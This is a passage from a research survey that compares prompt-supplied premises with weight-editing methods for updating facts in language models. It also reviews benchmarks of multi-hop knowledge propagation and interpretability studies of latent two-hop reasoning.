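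The 65.6 percent is more puzzling at first, because GPT-3 could have answered all of these questions by copying, yet it failed on about a third. So it did not simply copy every time. It seems to have had trouble recognizing that the premise applied, which fits the view of Yamin and colleagues that second-hop premises are harder. However, the scores for random entities are slight evidence against that view. The scoring was also lenient in every case, since an answer passed if the right name appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. For example, "Rome, Italy" would count as correct for the country.

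### Prompt against weights

Cohen and colleagues compared the prompt with ROME on two open models, LLaMA with 7 billion weights and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. Averaged over all tests and all three groups of facts, the prompt was ahead by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The first-hop results behind these averages vary a great deal:

| Model and kind of edit | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
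|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, recent facts | 47.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, recent facts | 54.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-NeoX, popular entities | 29.4 | 92.4 |

On recent facts, GPT-NeoX did much worse with the prompt than with ROME. With the same prompt format, it scored 92.4 percent on popular entities, 63 points higher than on recent facts. This difference is larger than the average advantage of either method, so the averages don't reliably predict how a model will handle a particular kind of premise.

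Part of the variation may come from the filters. The researchers applied them separately to each combination of model and method, so ROME and the prompt were not tested on exactly the same questions. If a method fails on the difficult edits and the filter removes them, its test becomes easier. GPT-2 and GPT-J have no prompt scores because at most 20 percent of the edits in each group remained testable.

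The models' wrong answers also differ depending on whether the fact is in the prompt or edited into the weights with ROME. Of 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave with the fact in the prompt, 71 percent were abstentions, 11 percent were the original answer, and 18 percent were wrong entities or unrelated text. After ROME edits, 45 percent were abstentions and 20.5 percent were the original answer. GPT-NeoX shows a similar contrast.

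When a prompted fact failed to propagate in LLaMA, the model seldom answered as if the prompt had not been there. Copying was not the usual mistake either, because a wrongly copied name would fall into the 18 percent. One possible reason for the abstentions is that "Imagine that" leads a model to treat everything that follows as fiction, about which it has no information. But the sample covers all six tests, so some of these abstentions may have been on questions unrelated to the premise.

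### Teaching a model when to copy

A bare premise can also change a model's answers about neighbouring facts that should stay the same. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured this on CounterFact. With only the new fact in the prompt, GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the old one 99.7 percent of the time for the edited fact and 91.0 percent of the time for paraphrases. For neighbouring facts, the correct old object was more probable in only 37.9 percent of cases, down from 83.2 percent without the premise. The figure with the premise was 32.3 percent for OPT with 175 billion weights, a far larger model.

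Zheng and colleagues mostly fixed this with 32 worked examples, each with a new fact, a question and an answer. Some examples repeat the new fact ("copy"), some reword it ("update"), and others have a question about a neighbouring fact, whose answer stays the same ("retain"). With all three types in the prompt, GPT-J kept 77.0 percent of the neighbouring facts, close to ROME's 78.5 percent, and OPT kept 85.1 percent.

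But the examples only teach a model to choose between two answers. The answer is always the object of the new fact in the copy and update examples, and the original object in the retain examples. None of them has a third answer, like "Italy" in the tower question. The evaluation has no multi-hop questions either. High scores on it show that a model can tell which questions a premise is about, which is necessary but not sufficient for propagation.

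*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested the method on LLaMA-2 7B and reports 99.6 percent success on edited facts and 99.2 percent on rewordings, but 70.8 percent on portability, which covers related questions that depend on the edit. Work on choosing better examples continues, but the goals have stayed much the same. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines a successful edit by the fact itself, its rewordings and the unrelated facts that should not change.

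### What the prompt supplies

To see why a prompted fact tends to do better than a weight edit, it helps to split a correct answer into two parts. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, write the probability that an edited model gives the new correct answer $CA$ to a question $Q$ as

$$P'(CA \mid Q) = P'(CF \mid Q) \cdot P'(CA \mid Q, CF)$$

where $CF$ stands for the counterfactual facts that support the answer. The first factor is the chance that the model recalls these facts when it reads the question. The second is the chance that it reasons correctly once it has them. A fact in the prompt takes care of most of the first factor, because the model can read what it would otherwise have to recall. A weight edit has to get both right.

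They tested this on 5,037 questions that involve comparing, sorting, counting and simple arithmetic. The models were Tülu, a series based on LLaMA and trained to follow instructions. The score is the percentage of answers that changed from the original to the new correct one, averaged over the question types:

| Model and answer format | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
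| 7 billion weights, direct | 24.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| 7 billion weights, written steps | 31.3 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| 13 billion weights, direct | 27.8 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| 13 billion weights, written steps | 44.7 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| 33 billion weights, direct | 39.1 | 6.7 | not run |
| 33 billion weights, written steps | 54.8 | 12.5 | not run |

Putting the new facts in the prompt worked better than the other editing methods in every comparison, and it was the only method that clearly improved with model size. Hua and colleagues found that fine-tuned models had learned the individual facts and still reasoned coherently, but did not recall the new facts when a question required them.

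MEMIT failed for a different reason. Before editing, the final answer followed from the stated facts in 87.4 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's written explanations. After MEMIT, this fell to 15.1 percent, and much of the text made no sense, so the result is weak evidence about whether edited facts can propagate. MEMIT is also designed for simple subject-relation-object triples, while some facts in this benchmark have a whole event as their subject or a relation with several correct objects.

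Some questions were still hard even with the facts in the prompt. The largest model reached 84.9 percent on comparisons with written steps, but only 46.7 percent on questions that add quantities and 35.1 percent on questions that subtract them. The addition and subtraction questions come with only about one changed fact each, so the model may have to recall other numbers as well as do the arithmetic.

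Hua and colleagues call the prompt condition an informal upper bound for editing methods. Editing can exceed this bound, since GPT-NeoX had already done better with ROME than with a prompt on recent facts. A model may ignore or contradict a sentence in its prompt, and a well-placed weight edit can then work better.

### The comparison in 2026

Almost all the models in these tests are now several years old, and newer weight editors have replaced ROME and MEMIT as the leading methods. Some try to address the second hop directly. IFMET, one of the methods that *CaKE* compares, edits both early and late layers because a fact that comes second in a chain may have to be available in later layers.

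How far a weight edit spreads also depends on the fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and found that edits spread more to related facts when training had already tied those facts closely to the edited one in the model's weights. When many facts that should stay fixed lay close to the edited one, more of them changed by mistake. These are correlations, but they suggest why a single score for a method can hide large differences between edits. Weight editing doesn't put the new fact in the prompt for the model to reason from, and its effects depend on how the model already stores related facts.

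*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, August 2026) reran RippleEdits on GPT-J and the newer Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 edits and the same subjects for every method so that the questions didn't differ between methods. Using a retrieval program to look up the edit and add it to the prompt had the best overall score on both models, 0.40 out of 1 on GPT-J and 0.44 on Qwen. ROME scored 0.13 and 0.15, respectively. AlphaEdit, a newer weight editor designed to disturb other facts less, scored 0.14 and 0.17. WISE, which keeps edits in a separate set of weights, with a check on each question for whether to use them, scored 0.34 and 0.14.

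Separate scores for facts that should change and facts that should stay the same give a more detailed picture:

| Method | GPT-J, should change | GPT-J, should stay | Qwen, should change | Qwen, should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Fact in the prompt | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| WISE | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
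| ROME | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

On GPT-J, WISE scored slightly higher than the prompt on the facts that should change, but lower overall because it damaged so many of the facts that should stay the same. On Qwen, its scores were close to those of the unedited model, as if WISE's separate weights were seldom used.

The scores of 0.40 and 0.44 do not show a decline from 2023, because this test must include many facts that the model never knew. The unedited GPT-J gave the right answer for only 17 percent of the facts that were supposed to stay the same. The 2023 filters were meant to remove questions about such unknown facts. The prompt raised this score to 28 percent, although the added fact should have made no difference. Some of the prompt's lead may therefore come from its format, which could help a model give a short answer, rather than from reasoning from the edit.

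The rerun is also a small study by one independent researcher, who discloses a bug that had invalidated an earlier round of the comparison. Prompting did not always perform better. On CounterFact, Singh found that GPT-J with retrieved facts kept only 46 percent of the neighbouring facts, compared with 70 percent for ROME. The same weakness appeared in 2023, when a bare premise also changed answers about neighbouring facts.

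Many benchmarks would not reveal this weakness. Singh took 1,689 questions from three datasets, among them *MQuAKE*, and tried every available action on each, including ignoring the edit and answering from memory. Every question asked for the answer after the edit, so ignoring the edit was never the only action that worked. A model that applies each premise to whatever comes next can still do well on these questions. When Singh removed the relevant edit for about half of the questions and left the other edits in place, answering from memory became the only correct choice for 52 of them.

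## Can models join a premise to facts they remember?

GPT-3 correctly answered more than 80 percent of the RippleEdits questions that required combining a counterfactual premise with a stored fact. Yamin and colleagues gave much newer models, including GPT-5, what looks like the same task, but with questions about cause and effect, and the models did little better than guessing. GPT-5 reasons at least as well as GPT-3, so the two tests probably measure different things.

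### Does rain make cacti grow?

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 (Thinking) and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question starts from a causal chain the model probably knows, $X_0 \rightarrow X_1 \rightarrow X_2$. The prompt replaces the first link with $X_0 \rightarrow Y_1$. The model should know from its training that $Y_1$ causes $Y_2$, and it has to decide whether $X_0$ causes $Y_2$. This is a first-hop premise, where $X_0$ corresponds to the Eiffel Tower, $Y_1$ to Rome and $Y_2$ to Italy.

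They compared four kinds of premise, with these examples:

| The premise | What the prompt assumes | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? |
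| Is irrelevant | Eating fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? |

Yamin and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with and without written steps. They also fine-tuned it on 160 counterfactual examples with written explanations, but could not fine-tune GPT-5.

| The premise | GPT-4o and GPT-5 without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces | 90 to 100 percent | 90 to 100 percent |
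| Adds | 60 to 75 percent | about 90 percent |
| Contradicts | near 50 percent | slightly higher |
| Is irrelevant | high, with GPT-5 almost perfect | higher than GPT-4o before fine-tuning |

Llama 3.1 followed a similar pattern, except that fine-tuning made it worse when the premise was irrelevant.

The high scores in the first and last rows don't show that the models used the premise. Excessive rain damages infrastructure and leads to flooding whether or not the prompt mentions flooding or fatty food, so a model that ignored the premise would score just as well. Only the other two rows test whether a model can join a premise to facts it remembers.

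Yamin and colleagues suspect that training commercial models to be factual also makes the models less likely to depart from stored facts. They found that small transformers without such training relied too much on the premise instead, which would fit this explanation. But the small models also differed from GPT-4o in size, data and task, so the contrast is weak evidence for it.

### How much a yes or no can tell

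The correct answers in this test are less certain than "Italy". For example, if excessive rain made deserts expand, would it promote the growth of cacti? There would be more desert, but many deserts have no native cacti, and too much water kills cacti. A careful person could fully accept the premise and still answer no.

Causes also do not chain together as reliably as locations do. Anything in Rome is in Italy, but an effect of an effect is not always an effect of the first cause. Rain causes people to open umbrellas, and open umbrellas keep people dry, yet few of us would say that rain causes people to be dry. The prompt makes this worse by asking whether one event "logically" causes another. Rain doesn't logically cause anything, so a strict reading of the word supports answering no.

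A language model wrote the chains of events. For premises that contradict stored knowledge, it had instructions to produce the opposite of the real effect, with "Cancer -> Longer Life" and "Obesity -> Weight Loss" as examples. If the next event in the second chain were lower blood pressure, the model under test would have to decide whether obesity lowers blood pressure, given that obesity causes weight loss. The right answer is unclear, because someone who has lost the weight may no longer be obese. The paper reports no human check of the expected answers.

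What a score of 50 percent means depends on how often the correct answer is yes. If it is always yes, a model that ignores every premise would score close to zero, because it would answer no based on stored facts, such as that rain does not make deserts grow. In that case, 50 percent would mean that the premise changed about half of the answers. If yes and no are equally common, a model could score 50 percent by always answering no. Yamin and colleagues interpret the result as models switching between the stored fact and the premise, which is plausible but not the only possible explanation.

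They plot 95 percent confidence intervals but do not say how many test questions they used. With 100 questions, a score of 50 percent would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. That is too little to explain a fall from above 90 percent, so contradicting stored knowledge clearly affects the answers.

We can't tell from this test why a model answers wrongly. When the question asks for a name, answering "Rome" suggests that the model copied the premise, and "France" suggests that it gave the real-world answer it remembered. A wrong "no" is harder to interpret because the model could have ignored the premise, doubted the second link, or rejected the wording. GPT-5 (Thinking) works through intermediate steps before it answers, so it could have written down that rain expands deserts and considered what follows. It still scored near 50 percent, so I am not confident that the problem is joining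 the two facts rather than accepting the conclusion.

### Supplying only the facts a model lacks

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked questions whose answers are names, using a method that mixes facts from the prompt with facts from the model's memory. They object to counterfactual premises, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, because real knowledge does not change this way, so they instead use true facts that a model has missed or got wrong. For example, they ask a model that still names Rishi Sunak as British prime minister where the current prime minister's spouse was born.

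The TRACK benchmark splits each question into the single facts it requires. The model answers a question about each fact ten times, and the fact counts as known if the model's most common answer is correct. The model then answers the whole question twice, once without help and once with the facts it lacks listed after the question. If it knows where Keir Starmer's wife was born but not that he is prime minister, it is told only that he is prime minister and has to remember where she was born.

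Each of the 500 questions in the Wikidata part of the benchmark requires two to six facts. Feng and colleagues report how often models answered correctly, and how often they also included every required fact in their written reasoning.

| Model | Correct answer, no help | Correct answer, facts supplied | Answer and reasoning correct, no help | Answer and reasoning correct, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
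| Llama-3.2, 3 billion weights | 23.1 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.2, 11 billion | 32.6 | 34.0 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen-3, 1.7 billion | 17.1 | 90.9 | 4.5 | 83.6 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 26.8 | 91.6 | 10.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8 | 93.7 | 22.9 | 70.8 |

The Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly once they had the missing facts. They probably couldn't have done this if they were generally unable to combine facts in the prompt with facts they remember, although the test is easier than the question about the tower in several ways.

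Many of the facts date from after the models' training data, so a model may have no stored fact that conflicts with the new one, such as who holds an office. The share of facts that come from memory also varies. If a model lacks every fact in a chain, the prompt supplies the whole chain, and if it lacks the last fact, the prompt includes the final answer. The scores therefore combine chains that mix remembered and supplied facts with some that need no memory and some that a model could answer by copying.

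The Llama models gained almost nothing from the supplied facts. A Qwen model with less than a sixth as many weights as the largest Llama did far better, so size doesn't explain the result. Feng and colleagues conclude that the Llama models don't use the supplied facts faithfully. But even a model that could only copy should have gained on questions where the prompt contained the final answer. This suggests a more basic problem, perhaps in how these models handled a list of facts placed after the question.

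A correct answer did not always come from correct reasoning. Without help, GPT-4.1-mini answered about half of the questions correctly, but its reasoning contained all the right facts for fewer than half of those answers. Feng and colleagues explain that a model can start from a former president and still answer correctly if that president's spouse was born in the same place as the correct president's spouse.

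When the reasoning went wrong, the first error was sometimes in a fact the model had given correctly when asked about it separately, rather than in a fact supplied in the prompt. This supports the distinction Yamin and colleagues draw between overriding one fact and still retrieving the others.

Supplying many facts at once made the task harder for some models. Feng and colleagues pooled the missing facts from up to 500 questions, so most of the facts were irrelevant to any one question. The share of questions with both answer and reasoning correct fell from 83.6 to 22.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model, whereas GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8 percent. Qwen models declined even with thinking switched on, and the version with 8 billion weights fell from 73.6 to 11.2 percent.

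Every model answered at least slightly more of the Wikidata questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt. The warning in the paper's abstract, that supplying updated facts can make models perform worse than supplying none, applies better to other parts of the study. After fine-tuning on the missing facts, Qwen-3 8B answered 28.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 91.6 percent when the facts were in the prompt. On programming and mathematics, most changes were small, whether gains or losses. In programming, the "facts" are descriptions of library functions. The reasoning model o4-mini used all the required functions properly in 77.0 percent of its programs, but only 40.6 percent also worked, which more likely reflects the difficulty of programming than a failure to join facts.

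### Setting one fact aside and recalling another

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested the two halves of the problem separately. They first identified what a model believes by asking it, in several wordings, whether each of two competing answers is correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then gave the model one of three passages:

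- A supporting passage agrees with the model's answer.
- A plausible contradiction supports the competing answer and comes from the original dataset.
- An implausible contradiction is a version that GPT-4o rewrote to conflict with common sense or logic.

For instance, a model may have learned that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing. A plausible contradiction is that many work in medicine, engineering or trade. Sun and colleagues' example of an implausible contradiction is a passage that attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

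The instructions specify which source the model should use. In one task, it copies a sentence from the passage. In another, it answers from the passage alone and must set aside a stored fact. In a third, it ignores the passage and answers from memory. The last two tasks have four answer options each, while the copying task's score measures overlap with the accepted sentences.

| Task and model | Supporting passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
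|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer from the passage, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Answer from memory, Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Answer from memory, GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

Contradictions hardly affected copying, but they lowered accuracy on both of the other tasks. This was also true of GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study. When it had to answer from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a supporting passage.

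Some of the errors behind its 33.7 percent score on the memory task may be reasonable. The questions come from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable, and the plausible passages give realistic evidence for another answer. The prompt asks for "your own belief", which may change once the model reads such a passage. The rise to 71.8 percent with implausible passages fits this explanation, since they give the model little reason to reconsider.

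The result for answering from the passage is also less stable than it appears in the main table. Sun and colleagues concluded that the pattern stayed the same when they varied the strength of the instructions for Mistral-7B. This was true for the memory task, but with the neutral instruction to answer from the passage, the model scored 57.5 percent with plausible contradictions and 44.8 percent with supporting passages, the reverse of the main result.

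When Sun and colleagues made the plausible contradictions more convincing by adding an explanation, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 47.2 to 57.4 percent at answering from the passage but fell from 48.5 to 28.1 percent at answering from memory. A method that only makes models rely more on the prompt could therefore weaken the recall they also need to reason from a first-hop premise.

Another task tells the model to combine the passage with its own knowledge. When the passage plausibly contradicts that knowledge, the correct response is to select both competing answers. Qwen2.5-7B selected exactly those two in only 0.5 percent of cases. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 61.5, but a model that always selected only one of the two would score 66.7, so this F1 score doesn't show that the model could combine the two sources.

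Even a perfect score on this task would not demonstrate propagation, because the passage and the model's memory give conflicting answers to the same question, and the model only has to report both. To answer the question about the tower, the model has to combine a fact from the passage with a different fact from memory. *Task Matters* is evidence that models can make mistakes with either source, but it does not measure how often a model uses both correctly within one question.

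The study also raises a problem with using a language model to grade answers, as researchers often do. One passage recommended absurd treatments for toothache, such as applying motor oil, and the expected answer was that home treatment is possible. A model gave that answer along with the treatments from the passage, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the human graders agreed with each other. Feng and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5-mini, for grading, but the facts they supplied are true, so this kind of grading error is less likely.

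### When the whole chain is in the prompt

If models have trouble setting stored facts aside, they should still have trouble when they don't need to recall any. We can test this by putting every fact they need in the prompt, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that Rome is in Japan. It then follows from the prompt alone that the Eiffel Tower is in Japan, and stored facts can only interfere.

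*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterLogic, a benchmark of 1,800 logical arguments about nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Half of the statements about these categories reverse the true order, as in "All cats are Siamese". The model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from the premises, with instructions to disregard whether the conclusion is true.

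Joishy and colleagues had 11 models write out their steps on CounterLogic and five other sets of reasoning problems. Average accuracy was 72 percent when the conclusion agreed with stored knowledge and 58 percent when it conflicted, a gap of 14 points. The gap reached 27 points on one set of syllogisms but was only about 6 points on CounterLogic's "if A, then B" arguments. Adding intermediate steps to those arguments did not noticeably widen it.

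Negation made a larger difference. The gap was about 32 points on disjunctive syllogisms, which conclude B from the premises that A or B is true and that A is false. The question about the tower contains no negation, so the result for simple implications is the closer comparison.

The published gaps for CounterLogic come from valid arguments, where the correct verdict is always that the conclusion follows. A model that checks only whether the conclusion is true, without following the argument, will be right when it is true and wrong when it is false. The gap therefore includes both the accuracy that models gain from memory on true conclusions and the accuracy they lose on false ones, and only the loss is due to counterfactual premises.

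To reduce the gap, Joishy and colleagues also tried having the model first judge whether a statement is true and then, in a separate step, decide what follows from the premises. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Accuracy did not improve when both instructions were in a single prompt. They think acknowledging the conflict first helps a model separate what it knows from what follows from the premises.

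In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) used chains of facts instead of arguments. They took two- to four-hop questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose answers are spread over several paragraphs, and replaced every intermediate entity and the final answer with invented ones. They had a language model rewrite the paragraphs to match. A similar version of our question might place the Eiffel Tower in Velmar and Velmar in Ostrania. No model can remember that Velmar is in Ostrania, and when they tested two models without the paragraphs, neither answered any question correctly.

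They also added false trails. For each hop, they wrote a chain that branches off through a different relation and ends at an entity of the same type as the answer. In our example, one paragraph might state that the tower's iron came from Brenholt, and another that Brenholt is in Carvania. A model that just looks for a country could choose Carvania.

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of each change by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one:

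| What the prompt contains | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Counterfactual paragraphs | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Counterfactual paragraphs and false trails | 19.30 | 47.74 |

Counterfactual paragraphs lowered the models' scores by 8 to 10 points, and false trails lowered them by another 3 to 5. Gemini's second drop may be larger, about 6.6 points, because the paper's main results list a lower score for it on the full test, 44.27 percent. Its separate results for two, three and four hops agree with that lower score.

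The first loss may have causes other than interference from stored facts. When a model overlooks something in the original paragraphs, it can fall back on its memory. Yun and colleagues mention that a model correctly answered a question about the founder of a film distributor without any paragraphs. Invented names remove this help even where they don't conflict with stored facts. The rewriting may also have introduced errors, and the paper gives no human score for comparison.

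Longer chains were usually harder. GPT-4o's exact matches fell from 43.8 percent on two-hop questions to 31.9 percent on four-hop ones. Gemini scored about the same on two and three hops (44.9 and 45.1 percent) but fell to 40.7 percent on four. Each additional hop also adds another false trail, so the length of the chain may not be what makes these questions harder.

### What does the remembered fact add to the difficulty?

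The studies differ in their models, subjects and scoring rules, so comparing their results does not show whether a remembered link makes a chain much harder. Causal questions with a contradicting premise brought models down to 50 percent, while counterfactual paragraphs lowered Gemini's score by only 8 points. But guessing can get half of the yes/no questions right, and it almost never produces an exact match with an invented name. Comparing TRACK with CRiT-QA would suggest the opposite conclusion, because GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered over 90 percent of the TRACK questions for which it received only the facts it lacked, while no model reached 50 percent on CRiT-QA, where the prompt contains every fact needed.

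The comparisons within each study are more informative. In CRiT-QA, accuracy fell when counterfactual facts replaced true ones, even though the models didn't need to recall anything. The losses on CounterLogic are consistent with this. So when a model fails on a mixed chain, we can't assume that it failed to retrieve the remembered fact, because it might have made the same mistake if the prompt had included that fact.

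A fair comparison would use the same question in both forms. One prompt would state only that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the other would add that Rome is in Italy. If a model has stored the fact that Rome is in Italy but answers correctly only with the second prompt, it has trouble using that fact in the chain of reasoning. If it fails with both, it has trouble accepting the premise or following the chain. Splitting TRACK's results by how many facts each model received would approximate this comparison, although the questions in each group would still differ.

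None of the five studies reports separate scores for first-hop and second-hop premises on commercial models. CRiT-QA changes every link at once, and the contradicting premise in the example from Yamin and colleagues changes the first link. Their claim that second-hop premises are harder therefore rests on the structure of the task and on their small transformers. GPT-3's mixed results on RippleEdits do not settle it. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the results may understate what models released in 2026 can do.

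## How does a model combine two stored facts without writing the middle step?

Most of what researchers know about latent reasoning, in which a model makes both hops inside its layers, comes from questions that have no premise and rely on two stored facts. The first study by Yang and colleagues, with its question about the singer of "Superstition", found substantial evidence that models recall the bridge entity, but only moderate evidence that they then use it for the second hop. Only the evidence for the first hop grew stronger with model size. The results also varied widely between types of question.

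Biran and colleagues then looked for the layers in which each hop happens. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono.

### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

Two tokens in this prompt matter most. The last token of "Imagine" completes the phrase "the performer of Imagine", so it is the earliest point at which the model could identify the performer. The model predicts the next word at "is", the last token of the prompt.

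Biran and colleagues found three steps. In early layers, the hidden state at "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon. In the middle layers, attention moves information from "Imagine" to "is". In later layers, the hidden state at "is" comes to encode Yoko Ono.

The researchers compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately. For LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they studied 379 successes and 371 failures, all of which had passed their filter for shortcuts.

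To find out what a hidden state encodes, the researchers used a method called Patchscopes, which has the model put the state into words:

1. Run the model on the question and record the hidden state at "Imagine" after one layer, for example layer 9.
2. Give the model a second prompt, a list of names with a short description of each, such as Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The list ends with a placeholder, "x".
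3. At some layer of this second run, replace the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one.
4. Let the model continue the list. If it continues with John Lennon, the recorded state counts as encoding him.

The researchers repeated this for every combination of layers in the two runs, with three continuations each. They counted the bridge entity as formed at the first layer of the original run for which any attempt worked.

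To test whether information moves from "Imagine" to "is", they used attention knockout. In each attention head, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on a score $s_{ij}$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Setting $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight zero, so nothing passes from $j$ to $i$ in that layer. Here $i$ is "is" and $j$ is the last token of "Imagine". The researchers blocked this connection in seven neighbouring layers at a time, because information can pass between the two tokens in several layers. If the answer changes, it depended on information passed through that connection in those layers. They also counted information as having moved if they could detect the bridge entity at the prompt's last token, either with Patchscopes or in what a single layer added there.

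For LLaMA 3 8B, they found each step in the following shares of questions and, on average, at the following layers:

| Step | Successes | Mean layer | Failures | Mean layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity forms at the end of the first description | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| Information moves to the last token | 78% | 10.15 | 83% | 7.45 |
| Answer forms at the last token | 74% | 13.5 | 40% | 17.2 |

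In the successful cases, the order of the averages fits the three steps. The model begins to favour the answer as its next word much later, at around layer 27. At that stage, MLP contributions ranked the predicted word first more often than attention contributions did in all six models tested.

Patchscopes never found the bridge entity at "Imagine" or its equivalent in more than half of the successes, which is a reason for caution. Some of these misses must come from the method itself, because it also missed the answer at the last token in 26 percent of the successes, even though the model went on to write it. In other cases the model may have reached the answer another way, such as through a direct link that the filter failed to catch.

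The layer numbers are also inexact. In a Patchscopes test, the later layers of the second run can process the recorded state further. Layer 9 is where the state contains enough for the rest of the model to name Lennon, which may be earlier than the layer where the original run could use his identity. This extra processing might also explain why Patchscopes found the correct answer at the last token in 40 percent of the failures.

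It is also unclear what moves to the last token. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at that token in only 37 percent of the cases LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, and on average at layer 14.3, slightly later than the answer. Knockout shows that the answer depends on information from "Imagine", but that information need not be Lennon's name. If the MLPs at "Imagine" have already retrieved facts about him, including his marriage, attention could carry "Yoko Ono" directly to the last token.

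### Why the second hop can come too late

Suppose a model stores Lennon's marriage to Ono only in layer 10. The prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" names Lennon, so the model can retrieve the fact when it reaches that layer. When the prompt is "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", the model must first identify the performer as Lennon. If it does so by layer 9, it can still use the fact in layer 10. If it does so only in layer 12, layer 10 has already run, and the later layers do not contain the fact. The model can therefore fail to combine the two facts even when it can state each one separately.

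Real models probably don't store each fact in a single layer, and a second copy of a fact in a later layer would solve the problem. But Biran and colleagues suspect that the later layers often lack the fact needed for the second hop.

LLaMA 3 8B fits this account well. When it failed, the bridge entity formed three layers later than when it succeeded, and had not yet formed when information moved to the last token. The scoring may explain part of this second difference. In the successes, a knockout counted only if it made the answer wrong, whereas in the failures any change in the text counted.

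The other models fit less neatly. The last two columns below give the results of back-patching, the researchers' own test of the account.

| Model and number of layers | Bridge forms, successes | Bridge forms, failures | Rescued at end of first description | Rescued at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B, 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
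| LLaMA 3 70B, 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B, 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B, 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

In four models, the bridge entity formed later when the model failed than when it succeeded, though in one of them the difference was only 0.2 layers. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it formed slightly earlier in failures. A late bridge entity therefore can't be the only reason these models fail.

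### What back-patching can and cannot show

If the later layers lack the second fact, it should help to send a hidden state through the earlier layers again. Back-patching does this in three steps:

1. Run the model on the question and record the hidden state of one token after a later layer, $\ell_s$.
2. Run the model on the same question again, and at an earlier layer, $\ell_t$, replace that token's hidden state with the recorded one.
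3. Let the model continue from there and write its answer.

In the notation used earlier for hidden states, the second run has

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell_t)} = h_i^{(\ell_s)}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

For example, if the researchers move a state from layer 15 to layer 5 in a 32-layer model, it passes through layers 6 to 15 a second time. If the state represents Lennon by layer 15 and the fact about his marriage is stored in layer 10, the model can now use that fact. The method adds no information about Lennon or Ono, and the researchers don't need to know who the bridge entity is.

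Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on what someone could achieve by choosing the best pair for each question, which requires knowing the answer. Similarly, the finding that every correct answer stayed correct means only that at least one pair preserved it.

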